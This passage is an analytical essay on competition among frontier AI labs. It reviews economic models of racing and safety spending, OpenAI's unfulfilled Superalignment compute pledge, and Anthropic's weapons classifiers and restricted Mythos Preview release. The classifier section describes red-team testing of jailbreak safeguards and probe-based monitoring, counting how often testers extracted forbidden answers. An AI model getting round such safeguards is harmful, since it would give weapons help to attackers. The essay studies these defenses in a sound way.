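*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs go when they compete. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs in a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

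In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Gan fixes the safety share and lets each lab choose how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

In Gan's model, a lab adds to the risk of catastrophe every month it keeps a dangerous AI system in use, and again each time it trains a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. A lab that slows down therefore knows more by the time it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan finds that if safety research taught the labs nothing, they would have no reason to slow down, even together, because delay would only prolong the danger.

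At the end of the period, half of the industry's value goes to one lab as a prize for commercial leadership, and the three labs share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The labs also share the hazard, since a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each lab's research produces a third of the total risk, so a lab that slows down alone gets only a third of the protection it would get if all three slowed down. The other two benefit from its caution without slowing down themselves. Gan calls this the hazard externality. An externality is an effect on others that the decision-maker ignores.

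A lab that waits one more month loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, 0.25% because the money arrives later and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. If it waits alone, it gets only a third of the protection it would get if all three labs waited. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about three times its loss, or 8.25%. This would be an increase from 50% to roughly 54%. Under a common rule, all three labs arrive together, so delay does not change their odds and each gets the full protection. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by as little as 0.25%.

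| Case | Share of computing power on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The labs still reach the end in 69 months because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it by almost 2,900 over that period. Investors might not pay for that many chips if the models were barely improving.

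If one lab adopts the common-rule share alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. The reduction in risk is still large in absolute terms, but a lab that cared only about profit would never give up the prize to achieve it. Restraint on this scale would therefore be very strong evidence of commitment to safety.

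Gan also tests what happens if every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline. Racing labs respond by raising the share they spend on research to 75%, which leaves none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also limits research. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race.

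The response to the 25% rule is so extreme because Gan leaves labs' revenue from customers out of the calculation. Real labs need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably take some of the extra safety computing from research. Capability research would then slow, and the rule would reduce risk by more than Gan estimates.

### How Gan's results change with the inputs

The 18-month figure and the 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the advantage of arriving early at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow labs if they race at the assumed speed and for these reasons, but it cannot show how fast they will race.

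| Assumption | Racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 months, 75% risk | 69 months, 6% risk |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 36 months, 75% | 84 months, 4% |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% | 18 months, 25% | about 48 months, 4% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 29 months, 49% | 69 months, 6% |
| Arriving early matters twice as much | 15 months, 81% | 69 months, 6% |

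The common rule is slower and safer than racing in every row, but the difference varies a lot. The bottom two rows matter most for the real industry, because nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a lab. If the first-mover advantage is as weak as Askell and colleagues thought it might be, racing labs would slow down considerably on their own.

Gan's explanation also fails when the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% research share, even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general ones, but a reader who accepts the researchers' numbers has little reason to attribute a research share above 50% to the prize.

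In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race worse. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four would put in everything not reserved for safety. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish with delays, and publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

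### When profit alone slows the race

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share at the start and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. It examines when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

In their model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed, *g*, that is a fraction of the top speed at which a firm can advance its capability. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) as its own capability advances and shrink at a lower rate, β (beta), as its rival's advances.

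Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's progress cancels part of its own. If the rate of disaster is lower than this, racing is profitable and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α. If the rate of disaster is higher than that, a leader profits from slowing down for a time even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, either pattern can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

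With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.9. Two firms that start level on the threshold do better if both go slowly, with a payoff of 0.400 each, than if both race, with 0.345 each. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. It loses by slowing down first, which is the objection Amodei has raised to slowing down alone.

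The size of the risk therefore affects what outsiders can infer from a slowdown. Above the upper cutoff, even a firm that cared only about profit would slow down, so slowing down would be part of what competition requires. Between the cutoffs, a purely self-interested firm might also offer to slow down if its rivals did the same. A lab that slows down while its rivals race gives better evidence of its values, but only if the risk is low enough that a profit-seeking firm would have kept going.

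A leader already far above the threshold may keep racing even when risk is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining in danger the whole time.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. Between the cutoffs, the firms can keep to a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the same growth rates, their formula implies that a firm gains by cheating if it can multiply its profits by about 2.5 before its rival's response reaches the market.

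In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals raised the risk. Their teams choose only once, so the leader can use the information only to work out how much safety it has to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and that threat discourages cheating. Labs train new models continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation. It supports disclosure, provided that rivals learn about a breach soon enough to respond.

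### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how competition can keep firms racing despite a large shared danger. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good.

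Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race to build AGI, so it may as well join and hope to win. Suppose AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner if no catastrophe occurred, a catastrophe would cost every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. A firm acting alone would expect to lose $20 billion by building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival is certain to build AGI, however, a firm expects to lose $80 billion by staying out but only $50 billion by joining with an even chance of winning.

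Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Amodei's list of costly decisions included support for state regulation, but in this model a firm that cared only about profit might support it too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals will slow down as well. Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline prize is exactly three times that amount, so a slight change in the assumed prize would reverse the prediction.

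In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make development riskier. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with only a few firms.

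*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as quickly as possible despite expecting to lose money. It assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the winner gains no such advantage, which helps explain why high risk makes firms slow down.

### When competition raises safety

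None of these models includes customers who care whether the product is safe. When customers do care, competition can increase investment in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from quality.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. These mistakes cost the agency money by damaging its reputation or leading to penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

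An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. Suppose two agencies' services score 0.8 on Tsoy's scale of similarity, where 1 means identical. Each agency earns a profit of $459,000, and its cost per booking is 40% of the highest price anyone would pay. If safety training cuts one agency's cost per booking by an eighth, that agency's profit rises by $136,000 before paying for the training, and its rival's profit falls by $50,000.

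If the training costs $100,000, the agency gains by buying it, even though the two agencies' combined profit falls by $13,000. The other agency then has the same reason to buy it, and once both have, each earns about $20,000 less than if neither had. This is a race too, but it leads to more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If the services were much less alike, at 0.2 on the scale, the first agency's training would cost its rival only about $14,000, so the excess would be smaller.

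The model provider's safety training helps every agency, but the provider earns money from it only through the access fees it negotiates. If the training were worth $50 million to the agencies and the provider could capture only 40% of that through higher fees, it would spend no more than $20 million on the training. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

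Frontier labs are mostly in the provider's position when they sell to other businesses, so Tsoy's more optimistic result applies to their customers. The main model has only one provider, so it cannot show how competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would change their safety spending. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, which removes the trade-off that the race models depend on. The analysis covers ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

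### How a weak rule can lower safety

If providers spend too little on safety, a government might set a minimum standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that it matters where the government applies that standard. In the paper's model, a creator builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the system safer, and they share the revenue.

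In a simple case, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by creator | Safety of finished product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
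| 0.6 for the creator, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.5 to the product's safety. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, the creator can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.9. The specialist complies because a small profit is better than none. The creator earns more, but the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. Standards for both firms prevent this. In this example, both firms also earn more than they would without a rule, because each can rely on the other's contribution.

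Tsoy did not find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats costs more simply and leaves out competition between specialists. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either side increases investment in safety, although a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Since the two models give different results, regulators have reason to check whether a weak rule would backfire, and a rule that also binds the creator protects against that.

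### Who bears the harm, what buyers notice and how close rivals are

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model bear the losses from their own accidents, so they have a strong reason to prevent them. Each lab in Gan's model loses everything in a catastrophe, but it ignores the losses to its rivals and the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took losses to others into account.

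Liability can make a firm bear some of the harm it causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. The threat of liability has to come before deployment, since no court could collect damages after such a disaster. Ordinary damages are also limited by what a company can pay, and a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of harm.

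Buyers notice some failures much sooner than others. A business soon finds out if its chatbot invents refund policies, and it can switch to another company's model. It is much less likely to find out if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, and preventing that would not improve the answers its customers get. A lab that cared only about profit would therefore spend more readily on the first problem than on the second.

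A close rival gives a firm more reason to improve safety if buyers can see the difference, as with the two travel agencies. If buyers see only performance, a firm with a close rival has more to lose by taking precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Rivals can push the same lab both to make its model more reliable and to shorten its tests for dangerous abilities.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports that leading firms have rushed their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and argues that these firms neglect research into catastrophic risks. The reports fit the race models, but they do not show how much testing firms would have done under less competitive pressure. These models rarely predict that a firm that cares only about profit will pay to prevent rare disasters its customers cannot see, so such spending may be a sign of commitment to safety beyond what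 competition requires.

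## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The work was meant to prevent a danger that OpenAI's customers would not notice. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way to steer such a system. It aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years.

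OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that research. The pledged computing power also helped with recruitment, since the announcement was also a job advertisement. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

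### What the wording left open

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. Many people missed the difference. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the project in a headline as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

Even the 2023 amount is uncertain, because OpenAI did not say whether "secured" meant only chips it was already using or also chips it had contracted for. The two amounts can differ widely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the machines draw. Four months later, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it announced that it had secured more than 10 GW. It is also unclear whether the 2023 amount includes the machines on which Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models. The high estimate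 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is that these machines are about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that, according to one person familiar with the team that was supposed to get the computing power, OpenAI never told its members how to read the promise. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

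OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the computing power. In its opening summary, it promised the power to "this effort" in the same sentence that introduced the new team. Later, it promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The Superalignment team therefore had no clear right to all of it. But OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on misuse and on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so readers in 2023 had little reason to think that ordinary product safety would count toward the pledge.

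### How growth shrinks a fixed amount

OpenAI's finance chief later published capacity figures that help compare these readings. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. If OpenAI had secured roughly the 2023 figure, 200 megawatts (MW), by that July, then 20% of that capacity would be about 40 MW and 5% would be about 10 MW.

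| End of year | OpenAI's total capacity | 40 MW as a share of the total | 10 MW as a share of the total | A fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 20% | 5% | 40 MW |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 6.7% | 1.7% | 120 MW |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 2.1% | 0.5% | 380 MW |

In megawatts, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was equal to only about a fiftieth of its capacity two years later. As a share of computing power it fell further, because newer chips do more work per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, including hardware improvements, grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the share provided by the 40 MW fell to 1.25% and the share provided by the 10 MW to 0.3%.

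Growth also made it easier for OpenAI to deliver the computing late. If the pledge amounted to 10 MW for four years, the total was 40 megawatt-years, which OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied in about eight days. If it amounted to 40 MW, the total was four times as large, or about a month's work for the same fleet. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could leave nearly all of the work to the last few weeks and still keep its pledge.

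There was a technical case for giving the team more computing power later, since its plan called for vast amounts only once the automated researcher existed. But late research is less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how labs should divide their chips, and in that model early safety knowledge reduces more of the danger still to come.

The readings also differ in what they would cost OpenAI. Friar wrote that revenue had tracked computing capacity, and the published figures show about $10 million of annual revenue per megawatt in all three years. At that rate, 10 MW would bring in about $100 million a year, 40 MW about $400 million, and a fifth of the whole fleet at the end of 2025 nearly $4 billion. These estimates are rough because much of the fleet does research rather than serving customers, and revenue is not profit. Still, anyone who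 took the pledge to mean a fifth of the whole fleet would have credited OpenAI with a sacrifice nearly 40 times as large as under the 5% reading.

### The team's refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Leike left the company, and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would be reassigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

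Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. These people said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

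Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom fight did not cause it, and OpenAI may never have set the chips aside.

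Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they took a risk by talking. OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, although Altman said it had never enforced this. Leike's public account agreed with theirs, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so the team probably got much less than the promised fifth.

OpenAI might have doubted that a team of 25 could use so many chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 40 MW would run about 27,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1,100 per person. That might justify giving the team less, but it doesn't explain why leaders kept refusing requests from a team that was using far less than its supposed allocation.

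Commercial interest explains the refusals more easily. Friar called computing power the scarcest resource in AI and believed that more of it in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. A firm that cared only about profit would have welcomed the recruits and publicity in 2023 and then used the chips for its products.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20% of its computing resources into safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking and, if it did not plan to keep the promise, what percentage it was devoting to that research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The senators did not mention that the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

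Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He said the promise had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was keeping it. The 2023 limit was easy to miss in this wording, and NDTV reported the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman left the limit out of a post on 1 August, which Engadget quoted in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

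Kwon's point about the many teams was fair, since OpenAI had mentioned them in 2023. But OpenAI originally promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and "AI safety" is much broader. With the broader term, OpenAI could count ChatGPT's content filters, routine tests before a release, and perhaps even the monitoring that Constantin reported in 2026 toward the pledge. The 20% overhead of that monitoring is otherwise unrelated to the pledge.

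In his answer on the pledge, Kwon did not dispute that OpenAI had refused the team's requests, or give a figure for the computing power that safety work had used so far. OpenAI could have given one team too little and others plenty, but outsiders had no way to check.

In April 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is too little even if the pledge meant 5% a year. It fits the third reading that Kahn's source mentioned, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth, so the figure alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company that planned to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year would probably not have disbanded the team in the first year.

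Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." If safety-adjacent projects count, OpenAI could reach the pledged 20% without doing any of the research it described in 2023.

### How to write a pledge that outsiders can check

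Companies like to promise inputs such as computing power because they control them, whereas no lab can guarantee a result such as solving alignment in four years. A single percentage is also easy to remember, and the company gets the publicity at once but provides the computing power over several years.

A public promise works as a signal only if breaking it hurts the company that made it, and breaking this one did hurt OpenAI somewhat. Besides Sutskever and Leike, it lost at least six safety researchers in the months before Kahn's report. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leadership. Even so, OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity both tripled in 2024.

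A pledge that outsiders could check would have to settle these points:

| Question | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | Computing power "secured to date" | All chips in use each quarter, owned or rented |
| In what unit? | None | Chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's speed |
| On what schedule? | "Over the next four years" | At least 20% in every quarter |
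| For what work? | Superintelligence alignment | A published list of projects, with product safety counted separately |
| Who controls the chips? | OpenAI did not say | The head of a named team, without further approval |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An outside auditor who publishes the result each quarter |
| What if the company falls short? | Nothing | It announces the shortfall and makes it up within six months |

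The unit used to measure a computing target matters because a company can meet the target with old machines. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips can do about 1.8 times as much work as a megawatt of the older H100s.

A share of current capacity is also easier to audit than a fixed amount. With the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect, an auditor could tell whether a lab was using roughly 20% of its computing power for safety, but could not reliably detect 40 MW of safety work in a fleet of 1,900 MW, which is about 2%.

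Deciding which work counts as safety research is harder. Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or serving customers, as Gan notes, but telling safety research from capability research is more difficult, and genuine safety research can advance capabilities too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding most of this problem by having companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety allocation, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips for capability research would then pay for it alone but share the benefit with its rivals.

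Publication might lead companies to keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less informative about their strongest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code from the public, such as code that reveals a model's design, but give auditors the full records. It would start with a minimum of perhaps 5% of computing power and raise it to about 25% if the research proved useful and did not advance capabilities too much.

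A good pledge would also specify what the company will cut to free the chips. In Gan's model, taking them from capability research delays new AI systems, but taking them from customers does not. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, Gan finds that moving chips from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. Also cutting capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point in the baseline case.

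*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) similarly concluded that other promises need clear definitions and public verification. OpenAI now has outsiders who could do some of this verification. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If OpenAI also gave them its computing records, they could report how much of the 2023 pledge it had delivered before the four years end in July 2027.

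## Safeguards against misuse and what companies gave up for them

Outsiders could not check how much computing power OpenAI put towards its pledge, but they can often learn more about a safeguard built into a product. Customers notice when a model refuses a request or when they cannot buy it, and companies sometimes publish a safeguard's effect on running costs or test scores. Anthropic and Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, have both given figures for measures that make their models less useful to people planning attacks.

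### Anthropic's filters against help with weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its safety framework required them for models that could seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company did not yet know whether Opus 4 was that capable, but switched the protections on as a precaution and to improve them before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun preparing when its latest model did not yet require them.

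The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers that read each request, and the model's answer as it appears, and block dangerous weapons information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and designed them to stop long, detailed help with a whole weapons project rather than single facts anyone can look up.

ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. One control requires two people to authorise access. A lab that cared only about profit would pay for much of this security, since the weights are among its most valuable property. It would have less reason to pay for the classifiers, because most customers never ask about weapons.

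The classifiers use computing power, and they annoy customers when they block a harmless question. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the method in January 2025, put the computing overhead of monitoring at 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

At that 23.7% overhead, the classifiers could have become one of Anthropic's larger expenses. Denain and Wu estimated that the company spent $2.7 billion on computing power to serve users in 2025, which would put the cost of the classifiers at about $640 million. The actual cost was lower because Anthropic did not use the classifiers on every model.

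### How engineers cut the price

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a much cheaper system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people search for weaknesses in four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if it let a tester get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
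|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Most of the saving came from no longer running a compute-heavy classifier on every harmless conversation. In the design that uses the least compute, the first check is a probe, a short calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a fuller classifier, and the system then combined the two results.

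Protection does not seem to have weakened. Testers found one serious weakness in the cheapest design, where the original design's rate would have produced about four. With numbers this small, luck could explain the difference, so the cheapest design may be no stronger than the original.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computing used by the original classifiers, not by the main model. If the original classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's computing, the new system would add about 0.8%, and the $640 million would fall to about $22 million. The new system refused one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

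Suppose the classifiers are worth $50 million a year to a lab in contracts and avoided liability. If they cost $640 million, the lab would run them only if it valued the protection for its own sake. If they cost $22 million, any lab would gain by running them, so outsiders could infer little from a lab's decision to keep them.

The research was expensive. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design alone. But a lab that had already decided to keep its classifiers would have paid for this research to save money. Anthropic's decision to switch them on in 2025, when they cost more and the company wasn't sure it needed them, is better evidence of its values.

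In a review of its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It warned that this might not be true of the safeguards that more capable models will need. For example, a single company may be unable to secure its systems against the most capable state attackers.

### Which rivals copied the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI has used a similar two-stage system. Its first stage is a fast filter that checks whether a conversation is about biology. Anthropic reported that "some companies" had added classifiers against biological weapons since it introduced its own.

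Competition does not seem to require every company to use these classifiers, since only some have adopted them. The companies that copied them may have shared Anthropic's concern, or they may have wanted to avoid being the lab whose model helped a terrorist. Now that the classifiers cost less, the second motive is enough to justify using them. Anthropic also published its design, which made it easier and cheaper for rivals to match its protection.

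Outsiders can see some of what Anthropic gave up, because the classifiers refuse some researchers' legitimate questions. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own papers for the computing cost. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic would keep the classifiers if they became more expensive, because the cost has fallen.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, says that the company will keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, whatever its rivals do. Because the promise sets a level of robustness rather than spending, Anthropic can keep it while paying less each year. The promise would be seriously tested if attackers improved so much that the same protection again cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

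### Why Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

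Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had an equally good model. It offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

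The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure values them at the price customers would pay rather than the cost of the computing. Anthropic gave up more in sales by waiting nine weeks before it sold a model of this class to everyone. Its third-quarter figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or about $8 billion in nine weeks. Nobody outside the company knows how much a general release would have raised sales, but a 5% increase would have brought in about $400 million and a 20% increase about $1.6 billion.

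These estimates assume that Anthropic had enough chips to serve the extra customers. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics suspected the company had limited Mythos because it could not handle the demand. Anthropic said that its only motive was safety. The suspicion grew as outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was and people across the industry discussed how unreliable Anthropic's services were.

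If the sceptics were right, Anthropic gave up much less. A company with no spare chips can sell a new model only by taking chips away from its old ones. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $10 from an old model and would earn $12 from Mythos. The company then loses $2 an hour by withholding Mythos, rather than the full $12. The high price of Mythos Preview fits this explanation, since a model that needs a lot of computing costs more to run. But a company might also charge a high price because it has no competition.

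### What later releases reveal about the motive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some dangerous topics to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Version for everyone | Version with fewer safeguards | Who could use the version with fewer safeguards | Price per million tokens, in and out |
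|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | $25 and $125 |
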